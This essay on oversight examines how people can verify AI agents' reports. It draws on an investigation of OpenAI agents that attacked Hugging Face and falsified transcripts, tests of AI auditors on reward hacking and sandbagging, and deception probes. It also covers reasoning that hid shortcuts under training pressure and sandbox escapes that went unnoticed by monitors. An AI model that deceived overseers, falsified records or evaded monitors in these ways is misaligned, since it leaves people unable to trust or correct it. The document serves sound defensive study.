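On their second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. Of 100 messages picked at random, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could identify the senders of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. After a larger test, OpenAI estimated that the transcripts the investigators had been studying covered about 30% of the activity.

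OpenAI then invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. They already had some of these transcripts. This time Sol traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact actions that produced them, and another six to an agent but not to a specific action. If the transcripts had covered only 95% of the messages, Sol would have been able to trace at least 99 of 100 to an agent about 4% of the time. Some transcripts had gaps, so METR estimates that the data include a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board.

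The tracing still relied on Sol, but it was a much better use of Sol than asking whether the agents had been deceptive. When Sol attributes a message to an author, a person can check the transcript at that point. A judgment about how deceptive 1,300 agents were is much harder to check. The test could also fail, and it did fail the first time it was run.

The fuller data changed the investigators' account. They learned that a recurring word in the messages was an agent's name, not a phase of some project as they had thought. They also found that at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified entries. An earlier search for deception had missed these. A later search aimed specifically at tampering found the 96 but missed several other cases the investigators knew about.

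All the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious experiments. In one, the false text was the word "SPOOFTEST". METR concedes that a thorough falsification might leave no trace in a transcript, but argues that agents would probably have made some half-successful attempts first, and that the investigators would expect to have seen some of them. This is a good argument about agents that were learning as they went and sharing their progress on a message board, but it would be much weaker for agents that already knew how to falsify a transcript when they started.

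The investigators couldn't be sure that the message board was intact either, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. Sol found that agents had tried to delete messages, but it found no successful deletions. METR thinks major changes are unlikely.

Other checks were more limited. The investigators read many messages and transcript passages themselves, but Sol had usually chosen the transcript passages. The transcripts didn't record when each action took place, so Sol helped estimate the times, and OpenAI retrieved 20 exact ones for comparison. Hugging Face provided some evidence from outside OpenAI. It reported cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, and in the transcripts, agents found at about that time that their stolen credentials had stopped working.

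### Two tests of AI auditors

Hall and Thompson tested how reliable an investigation like this is. They asked five models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to find cases of misbehaviour that METR's human reviewers had already labelled in an older collection of transcripts.

When the auditors wrongly flagged 5% of innocent transcripts, the best of them caught nearly all the *reward hacking*, in which an agent cheats to get a good score, and about 80% of the *sandbagging*, in which an agent hides what it can do. Catching more misbehaviour meant more false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not for catching nearly every case.

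Suppose three of the safety officer's 1,000 reports are false, and an auditor catches 80% of false reports but also wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. It will flag about 52 reports, two or three of them false. The officer can check only ten reports by repeating the experiments. Picking those ten at random from the flagged reports gives about a 39% chance of finding at least one false report, compared with 3% when picking from all 1,000. An honest auditor is therefore a great help even if it raises many false alarms. If a dishonest auditor never flagged the three false reports, an officer who checked only flagged reports would have no chance of finding them.

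Estimating how common misbehaviour is requires less precision, because the officer can correct for known error rates. If the auditor flags 80% of false reports and 5% of true ones, and it flags 8% of a large set, then about (8% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%), or 4%, of the reports in that set are false. The officer needs human labels to measure the 80% and the 5%, and the correction will be wrong if the auditor does worse on the officer's reports than on the labelled ones.

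The sandbagging was mostly artificial, since researchers had told models to sabotage their tasks and then removed those instructions from the models' reasoning. Some of the reward hacking was also easy to spot. In one case, OpenAI's o3 rigged the function that scored its work and explained in its reasoning that the function would now treat every answer as correct. All the auditors caught it. Because the human reviewers had also worked from the transcripts, the test doesn't show how auditors would do if the transcripts were false.

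*How good are slop-vestigators?*, a study from September 2026, gave models a more open-ended task. The title comes from Greenblatt, who had called the work at OpenAI a "slop-vestigation" because it relied heavily on unreliable agents. The study used a different incident, in which OpenAI agents wrote to one another on a public German wiki. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), the agents posted 18,000 messages there in six weeks. Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues had investigated the incident and published the wiki's logs with their report.

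The study gave the logs to twelve models and asked each to work out what had happened. Each model had three attempts with a limit of ten minutes, three with 30 minutes and three with two hours. Coverage of 38 findings from that human report made up 70% of the score, and the quality of the opening summary made up the other 30%.

Claude Opus 5 had the best average, 51.5%, followed by Sol with 48.6%, so the best AI investigators reported roughly half of what people had found in the same logs. The scoring was strict, because a finding that a model only half described earned nothing. More time usually helped. Sol scored 29% with ten minutes and 38.8% with 30, although some models did worse with two hours than with 30 minutes.

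*How good are slop-vestigators?* had several weaknesses, one of them caused by an AI error. The researchers explain in the comments that they had asked an agent to count the words of prose in the human report so that they could set a fair length limit, but the agent stopped counting partway through. They noticed only later that the 3,000-word limit might be too short. When they allowed some of the models 5,000 words, scores rose by about three percentage points on average, and by six for GPT-6 Astra.

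An AI model also marked the reports. Its marks were within 0.1 of the researchers' in 26 of 30 cases, but the researchers had seen its marks before settling on their own. The models also received a fixed set of logs, so they didn't have to notice that most of the evidence was missing. Noticing this was perhaps the most important thing the investigators did at OpenAI.

The study also tested whether OpenAI's models were protecting their developer, and found no statistically significant bias towards either OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI's models were less likely than other companies' models to suggest that the agents on the wiki came from inside an AI company, which looks suspicious because some weaker models did suggest it. But they still tended not to make the connection when the researchers altered the logs so that the agents seemed to be Anthropic's. Sol made it somewhat more often in the altered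 version (24% against 15%), as we'd expect if it were shielding OpenAI.

OpenAI's models may just be more cautious about claims they can't prove. The researchers put the chance of a cover-up at about 5%. A reader suggested that Astra might have recognised its own writing style despite the changed names. The researchers thought this fairly unlikely but worth testing. Whatever the reason, an overseer with a report from one company's model would benefit from a second report from another company's model.

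That second report may be hard to get. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 refused to take part in Hall and Thompson's test. In the wiki study, Fable 5.1 refused every request, and a weaker model took over from Opus 5 during each of its three two-hour attempts. If OpenAI's investigators had asked a rival company's best model to check Sol's work, it might have refused.

Human readers can catch sabotage that an automated auditor misses. Anthropic tested its auditing methods on three models designed to commit sabotage. Its automated auditor identified only one. A person caught the other two by reading some of the transcripts the auditor had scored as most concerning.

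### Britain's German agents

People were deceived through sources they trusted long before AI, and some of those cases show how a deception ends or fails to end. During the Second World War, British intelligence captured or recruited practically every German agent in Britain and used many of them to send false reports. J. C. Masterman, the Oxford historian who chaired the committee that coordinated their reports, described the system in a 1972 book.

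German intelligence compared its agents' reports and found that they agreed with one another. In 1944 they also agreed with radio signals that the British sent to simulate an army gathering in south-east England. The British controlled the agents as well. The most successful agent, the Spaniard Juan Pujol, reported on behalf of 27 sub-agents whom he and his British handler had invented. Much of what he sent was true but harmless, or arrived too late to be useful. Three days after the Normandy landings he reported that they were a diversion. Germany kept strong forces near Calais for weeks and awarded him the Iron Cross.

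Germany never exposed Britain's double-agent system. It had few ways to check the agents' reports independently, since by 1944 its aircraft could seldom get over Britain to take photographs. The British could check their deception far better, because they were reading German intelligence's coded messages and could see which lies it believed. The system was nearly exposed in the spring of 1944, when the Germans arrested Johann Jebsen, one of their own intelligence officers, who knew that at least one of the agents was working for Britain. As far as anyone knows, he never told them.

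### The CIA's Cuban agents

The CIA had less luck with the people it recruited in Cuba. The United States closed its embassy there in 1961 and had no diplomats in the country until 1977, so the agency relied heavily on what its Cuban agents told it. Some of these agents had passed lie-detector tests.

In June 1987 Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer, defected in Vienna. He told the CIA that nearly all of its Cuban agents, several dozen people, had been working for Cuba. Some had done so for many years, and Cuba had run such agents since the 1960s.

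A defector can also lie, and Cuba could have sent Aspillaga to make the CIA distrust loyal agents. But Cuba itself confirmed his story within weeks, when Cuban television showed secretly filmed footage of CIA officers at work and introduced some of the double agents as heroes.

### Volkswagen's emissions tests

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official laboratory tests in the United States because their software could recognise a test. It ran the pollution controls fully in the laboratory and reduced them on the road. The regulators ran the tests themselves with good equipment, but the car's software controlled the emissions they measured.

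The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had engineers at West Virginia University measure the exhaust of three diesel cars as they were driven. It expected to show that American diesels were clean, but a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, although both cars passed in a laboratory.

The results came out in May 2014, but Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update that didn't fix the problem. It admitted the cheating to regulators only in September 2015, after they had run more tests of their own and threatened not to approve its new models. By then it had been selling the cars in the United States for about seven years.

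Of the four cases, this one most resembles the problem of models that behave differently when their input looks like a test, and more laboratory tests would not have exposed the deception.

### Wirecard's missing cash

Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed to hold €1.9 billion in accounts that a trustee managed in Asia. The accounting firm EY approved Wirecard's financial statements for about ten years. For part of that time, EY accepted documents from Wirecard and the trustee as evidence of the cash, without confirming it directly with the bank. As in the Horizon cases, the people who controlled the records also had the most to lose from an honest answer.

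The *Financial Times* began publishing doubts about Wirecard's accounts in 2015. In 2019 Germany's financial regulator responded by temporarily banning investors from betting against Wirecard's shares and filing a criminal complaint against two of the paper's journalists. Another accounting firm, KPMG, carried out a special audit and reported in April 2020 that it couldn't verify important parts of the business.

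That June, two banks in the Philippines said that documents showing Wirecard's deposits with them were fake. Within days, Wirecard admitted that the cash probably didn't exist, and then filed for insolvency.

### How far the comparison goes

| Case | Who controlled the evidence | Checks it passed | What exposed it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German agents in Britain | British intelligence | Comparison with other agents and radio signals | Nothing during the war | Most of the war |
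| The CIA's Cuban agents | Cuban intelligence | Lie-detector tests | A defector | More than 20 years |
| Volkswagen | Software in the cars | Official laboratory tests | Measurements on the road | About seven years |
| Wirecard | The company and its trustee | Yearly audits | The banks' own statements | At least five years after the first public doubts |

In all three exposed cases, the decisive evidence came from a source the deceivers didn't control. More evidence from sources they did control would have made little difference, because Pujol's handlers could have added to his 27 invented sub-agents and Wirecard could have produced more documents.

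The checks that exposed Volkswagen and Wirecard weren't especially difficult. Portable equipment for measuring exhaust already existed, and auditors routinely write to banks, but nobody in charge had thought such a check necessary or insisted on it. Germany and the CIA, by contrast, had no easy way to see for themselves what was happening in Britain or Cuba.

The people who were deceived also had reasons not to investigate closely. A German spymaster gained prestige from having a star agent in London, and a CIA officer got credit for recruiting one in Havana. AI companies could be in a similar position if a clean audit lets them release a model. Even good evidence may then take time to have any effect. In the Volkswagen case, it took 16 months.

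We can't use these four cases to estimate how often people detect systematic deception. Exposed deceptions are much easier to find than successful ones, so a list of famous cases would look much the same whether investigators expose most deceptions or hardly any. We know about the German agents mainly because the British eventually told the story. We also can't use the length of these deceptions to predict how long an AI deception would last, because AI agents can produce a year's worth of reports in days.

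The investigators at OpenAI also had one advantage over the CIA and Wirecard's auditors. Most of the records they had were probably genuine, and the doubtful part was Sol's reading of them. Someone with more time or a better model could correct Sol's mistakes by rereading the transcripts, which would not be possible if the transcripts had been false from the start.

AI agents differ from human conspirators in ways that could help or hurt an overseer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote down their thoughts, while Pujol's spymasters in Berlin had no way to read his. But human deceptions depend on everyone involved staying loyal, and people like Aspillaga sometimes change sides, which overseers can't count on AI agents to do. Many of the agents in the July attack recognised that it was wrong or outside their task, and at least one refused to join in. Sol's search of all the transcripts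 found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it did.

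## Checks that do not depend on the AI's word

Overseers can't count on AI defectors, so they need some evidence the agents couldn't have written. Philosophers have discussed the role of such evidence mainly in connection with recordings.

### Recordings as a backstop

Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues that audio and video recordings act as an *epistemic backstop*, keeping people's statements honest in two ways. Sometimes a recording exposes a falsehood. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, until he had to hand over a tape from his own office on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. He resigned within weeks. More often, Rini thinks, recordings work as a deterrent, because people who know they may have been recorded have a reason to be accurate, even if they aren't especially honest.

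Recordings can check testimony because they aren't themselves testimony. Rini had visited a Greek temple in Sicily, and an 1857 painting of it looked wrong to her. A photograph showed that the painter had moved things around to improve the composition. A camera records whatever is in front of it. As Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* notes, we don't have to rely on the person filming, who might not have noticed what we see.

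Deepfakes are fabricated recordings made with machine learning. Rini worries that people will believe them, but she worries more that anyone caught on tape will be able to call the tape a fake. In 2016 Donald Trump's campaign denied that its manager had grabbed a reporter's arm, and journalists then found two videos, from different angles, that showed him doing it. The second video was convincing because nobody could have faked it overnight. Once people can, we will be able to trust a recording only as much as we trust whoever supplies it.

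Other philosophers are less alarmed. Habgood-Coote's *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (2023) argues that deepfakes are much less worrying once we recognise the social norms behind our trust in recordings, and that faked photographs are a useful precedent. In 1920 Arthur Conan Doyle vouched for photographs of fairies that two girls had faked with cardboard drawings, but photography survived such fakes. Rini replies that we could still check photographs against video. Sorell's *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections* (2022) argues that where there are sophisticated mass media, deepfakes can do major harm only under particular conditions.

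These replies are reassuring about public life, where rival newsrooms have their own footage and a journalist who fakes a video may lose their career. The safety officer's laboratory has neither protection. Its closest equivalent to a recording is a machine's raw readings, and if the agents can edit those, relying on them still means trusting the AI.

Even a genuine recording can mislead people about how much of an event it covers. Rini mentions a theory that the commission investigating John F. Kennedy's assassination wrongly assumed that a home movie covered all three shots. On this theory, the first shot was fired before the camera was running, and fitting all three into the film's short span produced contradictions that conspiracy theorists seized on.

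### What makes a check independent

A check can serve the officer as a backstop if it passes three tests:

1. The AI cannot set its result.
2. The AI cannot predict when the overseer will use it.
3. A person can interpret it without AI help.

Wirecard's auditors relied on documents from the company and its trustee, so they did not control the evidence they were checking. The official emissions test failed because it was predictable enough for Volkswagen's cars to recognise. If an officer needs an AI agent to explain the result of a check, the officer is still relying on an AI report.

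The agents may know that checks happen. Rini's backstop works on people because they know someone may be recording. But the agents mustn't know which ten experiments the officer will repeat.

It's less clear that the threat of a check will make AI agents more honest. Rini's speakers worry about their reputations, while an agent may have nothing to lose unless the laboratory uses the results to train or replace it. Training on the results rewards honesty, but it also rewards skill at guessing what will be checked.

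| Check | Can the AI set the result? | Can the AI predict it? | Can a person interpret it unaided? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating work by hand | Not if the officer uses separate code and equipment | Not if the officer draws the experiments at random afterwards | Yes, while someone has the skill |
| Asking a third party | Not if the third party keeps its own records | Not if the officer varies the questions | Usually |
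| Signed records | Not the signature, but perhaps what the device measures | Yes, because the device signs everything | Yes, with simple software |
| Proof checker | Not if the checker is sound | Yes, but this gives it no advantage | Only if a person can read the formal statement |

**Repeating work by hand.** If the officer reruns the agents' script on the agents' data, the rerun will reproduce any false result. A proper repeat starts from the original materials and uses code that a person wrote or has read. The officer should also freeze the files once the agents have filed the week's reports, and only then choose what to repeat. The officer can pick one experiment out of 1,000 by rolling three ten-sided dice, rather than asking an agent for random numbers, which would let the agent choose.

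**Asking a third party.** Suppose the laboratory rents its computers, and the report on experiment 412 gives its running time as six hours. If the rental company's records show 20 minutes, something is wrong. The officer has to find the company's contact details independently, send the question personally and read the reply at its source, because an agent that handles the laboratory's email could write the reply itself. The company's staff may also use AI to answer, perhaps the same model. Even matching records show only that a machine was busy for six hours, so an agent that ran an easier experiment for that long would pass the check.

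**Signed records.** A measuring device can use a secret key to digitally sign each file it produces. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the device signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. If each record also contains a short fingerprint of the one before it, deleting a record leaves a visible break in the chain.

A signature shows where a file came from, but not that its contents are true. In 2025 a photographer found that a Nikon camera would sign a picture it hadn't taken if the user combined it with a new shot in multiple-exposure mode. Nikon suspended the signing service and revoked its certificates. An AI agent running an experiment could mislead overseers more simply by warming the thermometer, because the misleading readings would still carry valid signatures.

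### Proofs that anyone can check

The officer can accept mathematical work from a source they don't trust at all. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write proofs, and a small core program, the *kernel*, checks every step. The kernel applies the same rules regardless of who wrote the proof or why. Knowing about the check in advance doesn't help a dishonest agent, since only a valid proof will pass.

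But the proof establishes only what the formal statement says, and that may not be what anyone meant. Suppose the officer wants a program that sorts experiments by date, with a proof that it works. An agent writes the program and proves this:

*For every list of experiments, the program's output is in date order.*

A program that throws away the list and returns an empty one satisfies that statement. The agent also needed to prove that the output contains the same experiments as the input. Definitions can leave the same kind of gap, for example if the agent has defined "in date order" so loosely that every list qualifies. Familiar symbols can also have unexpected meanings. In Lean, dividing by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers, which don't go below zero.

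So a person has to read the statement, the definitions behind it and the list of unproved assumptions, which Lean can print. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, but the officer can't delegate it to an agent. A proof also can't establish what happened in the laboratory. Lean can establish that a program averages its inputs correctly, but not that the inputs came from experiment 412.

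### Testing a tool with another tool

A proof checker is itself software, as are the programs that verify signatures, and AI agents now write a lot of software. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how bad this problem can get in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His example was a *compiler*, the program that translates the source code people read into the machine code computers run. The attack goes like this:

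1. Change the compiler's source code so that, whenever it translates the program that handles logins, it adds a secret password.
2. Add another change so that, whenever the compiler translates its own source code, it puts both changes into the new compiler.
3. Translate this source code once, and install the result as the official compiler.
4. Delete both changes from the source code.

The source code of both the compiler and the login program is now clean, but the installed compiler still adds the secret password to the login program and passes the trick on to every later compiler built with it. Someone could read every line of source code and find nothing. Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you didn't entirely create yourself.

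In 2005 David A. Wheeler, building on a suggestion by Henry Spencer, worked out a practical test for this attack, which he called *diverse double-compiling*. It needs a second compiler from somewhere else:

1. Use the second compiler to translate the suspect compiler's source code. This produces a new compiler. Its machine code looks different from the suspect's, but it should behave in the same way.
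2. Use the new compiler to translate the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler is clean, the two outputs should be identical, since each is the result of a faithful version of the compiler translating the same source code. If it contains Thompson's trick, they will differ, because the second compiler doesn't insert it. A difference doesn't prove an attack, though. When Wheeler first tried the method, on a small compiler called tcc, ordinary bugs caused the mismatches. He later tested the widely used compiler GCC and showed that the method caught a deliberately corrupted compiler.

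The second compiler can be slow, old and bad at most things. It can even contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't corrupt this particular translation in the same way as the first compiler would. People can therefore use a small program they have read to test one that is too large for anyone to read.

Agreement between two compilers is much stronger evidence than agreement between two AI auditors. The auditors choose only between approving and rejecting, so they can easily agree by chance, but two compilers are very unlikely to match on millions of bits by accident.

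The officer can't run Wheeler's test on a language model, because a model has no readable source code from which a second tool could rebuild it exactly. But the officer can test the tools that the agents build. If agents wrote the program that analyses the laboratory's data, a short program by a human colleague should get the same answers from the same raw files. Programmers have also written separate checkers for Lean proofs, which can catch a fault in one kernel. Wheeler's test has a limit like Lean's, because it shows only that the machine code matches the source code. Someone still has to read the source code, since a secret password written there would pass the test.

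### Reading a model's internal activity

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines an AI system's *monitorability* as how well we can tell what it is doing from its actions, its outputs and other evidence. Some of that evidence doesn't depend on what the system says about itself. Researchers hope that a model's internal activity will be revealing in the same way as a suspect's pulse, which a liar may find hard to control.

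In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained probes on simple examples of honest and dishonest answers from a Llama model, then tested them on more realistic deceptions, such as a simulated trader hiding that it had used inside information. A probe set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers. This early result was encouraging, but the researchers still thought it wasn't good enough for a robust defence.

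A probe that worked this well on the officer's agents would be very useful. If three of the week's 1,000 reports were false, it would flag about 13 reports, usually including all three false ones. Repeating any ten of those 13 would almost certainly expose a false report, while repeating ten of the full 1,000 would expose one only 3% of the time. But Cooney and colleagues found that probes were 50% to 65% accurate on models trained to lie. A probe that was right 65% of the time about both honest and false reports would flag about 350, and repeating ten of those would expose a false report only about 5% of the time.

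To learn which kind of probe they have, overseers need to test it on known lies. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that we don't have suitable examples of *strategic* deception, in which a model misleads someone because of what that person will then believe.

Much apparent deception may be closer to a reflex, like an opossum playing dead, than to a poker player's bluff, which depends on what the other players will think. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum. Smith and colleagues also discuss a model that learned to favour loan applicants of certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model began describing the other applicants in more critical language, which fooled the monitor. It could have done this by plan or out of habit, and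 a probe that detects planned deception might miss the habitual kind, or the reverse.

Models also play roles, and a model that says something false in a role may not be lying, just as a novelist isn't lying when a character does. In one item from a widely used honesty test, the model is a secret agent guarding documents beneath the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well, in the style of a thriller, describing its posture and racing pulse. When asked who would be most likely to write prompts like these, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues also doubt whether the insider-trading scenario, one of those Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used, shows lying rather than role-play.

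A third difficulty is that a prompt may change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival Chinese model, ordinary questioning rarely got it to drop the claim. They think Gemini may have come to believe it, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake. After the prompts from the honesty test, however, telling the model that it could stop role-playing nearly always got it to drop its claim.

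None of the obvious ways around these problems is enough on its own. Researchers could ignore a model's motives and look only for statements it knows to be false, but they would still have to establish what it knows. They could train a model to hold a false belief and hide it, but the better it hides the belief, the harder it is to confirm that the training worked. They could rely on lies that a model admits to in its written reasoning, but a probe tested only on those may have learned to detect writing about deception, and would then miss a model that deceives without writing about it.

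Actions are more promising. Smith and colleagues point out that the most convincing evidence of deception is catching someone acting against what they claim to believe, and agents act much more than chatbots do. The officer's repeats could help by exposing reports from the agents the officer cares about as false, though not necessarily as deliberate lies.

Even perfect examples wouldn't guarantee a working probe, because a probe needs something inside the model that is consistently present when it deceives. Smith and colleagues imagine a model that is just a table of stored replies. Some of the replies would be lies, but they would be stored in the same way as the rest. Real models aren't like that, but deception may still have no single internal signature, just as a chess program can repeatedly make a certain kind of attack without any part of it being devoted to that attack.

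Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet show that a probe works on strategic deception, though they don't predict that probes will fail. The officer can therefore use a probe's alarms to decide which experiments to repeat, but the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that the AI is being honest.

### When reasoning turns into testimony

Monitoring models' written reasoning has caught more misbehaviour than probes have, including in Epoch AI's test and the attack on Hugging Face. This works because a model normally writes its reasoning to solve a problem, not to persuade a reader. That can change if training starts to reward reasoning that looks good.

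Google saw this happen on a small scale. In a training run that wasn't part of any released model, it accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes the effect, and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures. Words associated with cheating became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run.

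Suppose the 26% rise means that the model went from 100 shortcuts to 126. The number it mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. An overseer who counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned would have thought it was improving.

In a similar run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the model went on mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although it comes from a single comparison. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

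This is Rini's fear on a smaller scale. The reasoning began as something like a recording and became more like a statement to an examiner, and a reader couldn't have detected the change from the text alone. An overseer who wants to rely on written reasoning therefore has to know how the developer trained the model, and usually has to take the developer's word for it.

Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to control its reasoning better than any current model, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the relevant test didn't exist yet. Models may also start to write down less of their reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays reports that OpenAI's Astra would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual step-by-step reasoning.

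Watching only what models do is not enough. UK AISI had models try to break out of simulated *sandboxes*, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts in the weakest sandbox succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

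### How much checking is enough

That leaves the officer's ten repeats a week as the most dependable evidence. The deceptive agents in the earlier examples lied so often that a few repeats could expose them, but more careful agents might falsify only one report in 100.

Suppose a fraction f of the reports is false, and that repeating an experiment always reveals whether its report was false. One randomly chosen repeat misses with probability 1 − f. The chance that n repeats all miss is (1 − f)ⁿ, so:

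chance of catching at least one false report = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If f is 1%, ten repeats a week give about a 10% chance of catching anything in one week and about a 95% chance over 30 weeks (300 repeats).

| Share of reports that are false | Chance that ten repeats catch one | Repeats needed for a 95% chance | Time needed at ten a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 29 | 3 weeks |
| 1% | 10% | 299 | 30 weeks |
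| 0.1% | 1% | 2,995 | Nearly 6 years |

Now suppose that all 300 repeats agree with their reports. Of the 50 deceptive laboratories in our imaginary 1,000, only two or three would pass all 300 checks, along with all 950 honest ones. The officer's estimate of the probability that the agents are falsifying 1% of their reports should fall from 5% to about 0.3%.

The number of repeats needed hardly depends on how many reports there are. A laboratory that produced 100,000 reports a week would need the same 300 repeats to reach the same confidence. People can therefore keep a check on AI systems that produce far more reports than they could read.

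But agents that falsified 1% of their reports would file about 300 false ones in the 30 weeks before the officer could be 95% sure of having caught one. The laboratory might also have replaced the agents by then, and would have to restart the checks. And 300 clean repeats provide little evidence about rarer lies. Agents that falsified one report in 1,000 would pass all 300 checks about 74% of the time, so the officer's suspicion of deception at that rate should fall only from 5% to about 3.8%.

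Real experiments are noisy as well. If 2% of repeats disagree with honest reports by chance, 300 repeats will produce about six false alarms. The officer can check each alarm by running the experiment again. The chance that three repeats in a row disagree with an honest report is 0.02³, or eight in a million, provided the noise in each repeat is independent. Following up six alarms takes only a few extra runs.

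### Predictable checks and rare lies

The formula assumes that the officer chooses at random from all the reports, but a busy officer will prefer experiments that take an afternoon to repeat over those that take a month. If the agents notice, they can report every short experiment honestly and lie only about the long ones. The officer would then never catch a lie, no matter how many short experiments he or she repeated.

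Partial predictability is nearly as harmful. If the agents can foresee nine out of ten checks and report honestly on those, only 30 of the 300 repeats can still catch a false report. The chance of catching one drops from 95% to 26%, and a clean record should lower the officer's suspicion only to about 3.7%. The officer should therefore include a few long experiments, even though each one takes as long as several short ones.

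A deceiver might also need to lie only once, about the experiments that decide whether the laboratory releases a new model. If three reports in one week are false and all the others are true, checking reports from later weeks can't help, because they contain no lies to find.

Here the officer does better by concentrating the checks. Suppose 20 of the week's 1,000 reports bear on the release decision, and three of those 20 are false. Ten repeats spread at random over all 1,000 reports would catch at least one of the three about 3% of the time. Five repeats chosen at random from the 20 would catch at least one about 60% of the time, and leave five for the other 980 reports. The agents can probably guess that the officer will look hardest at those 20 reports, but they can't tell which five will be chosen.

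A person has to choose the 20 reports, because an agent that drew up the list could leave the false ones off it. The officer can ask what would have to be true for the release to be safe, then find the experiments that are supposed to show it. If a single false report could do serious harm, the officer should repeat every experiment on the list before anyone acts on the results, even if this delays the release.

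### Losing the skill to check

All of this assumes that someone can still do the experiments, and people who leave a task to AI may get worse at it. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues studied this at four endoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system to help doctors spot bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without the system, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before it arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

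The 19 doctors were experienced, yet their detection rate fell by about a fifth in a few months. The study wasn't randomised, so the AI system may not have caused the drop. The patients in the two periods may have differed, or the doctors may have been busier in the second. Colonoscopy is also very different from repeating machine-learning experiments. Still, the result gives a laboratory reason to measure its staff's skill rather than assume it.

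If the officer lost skill, the audit would weaken, but the results would not show it. If the officer recognises only half of the false reports they repeat, 300 repeats have a 78% chance of catching one instead of 95%, and a clean record should leave a suspicion of about 1.2% instead of 0.3%. An officer who assumed their skill was intact would trust a clean record too much.

A colleague could slip reports with known errors into the officer's weekly ten and count how many the officer catches without AI help. Repeating experiments by hand also keeps people in practice, so a laboratory that stopped because it had found no problems for a year might find it hard to start again.
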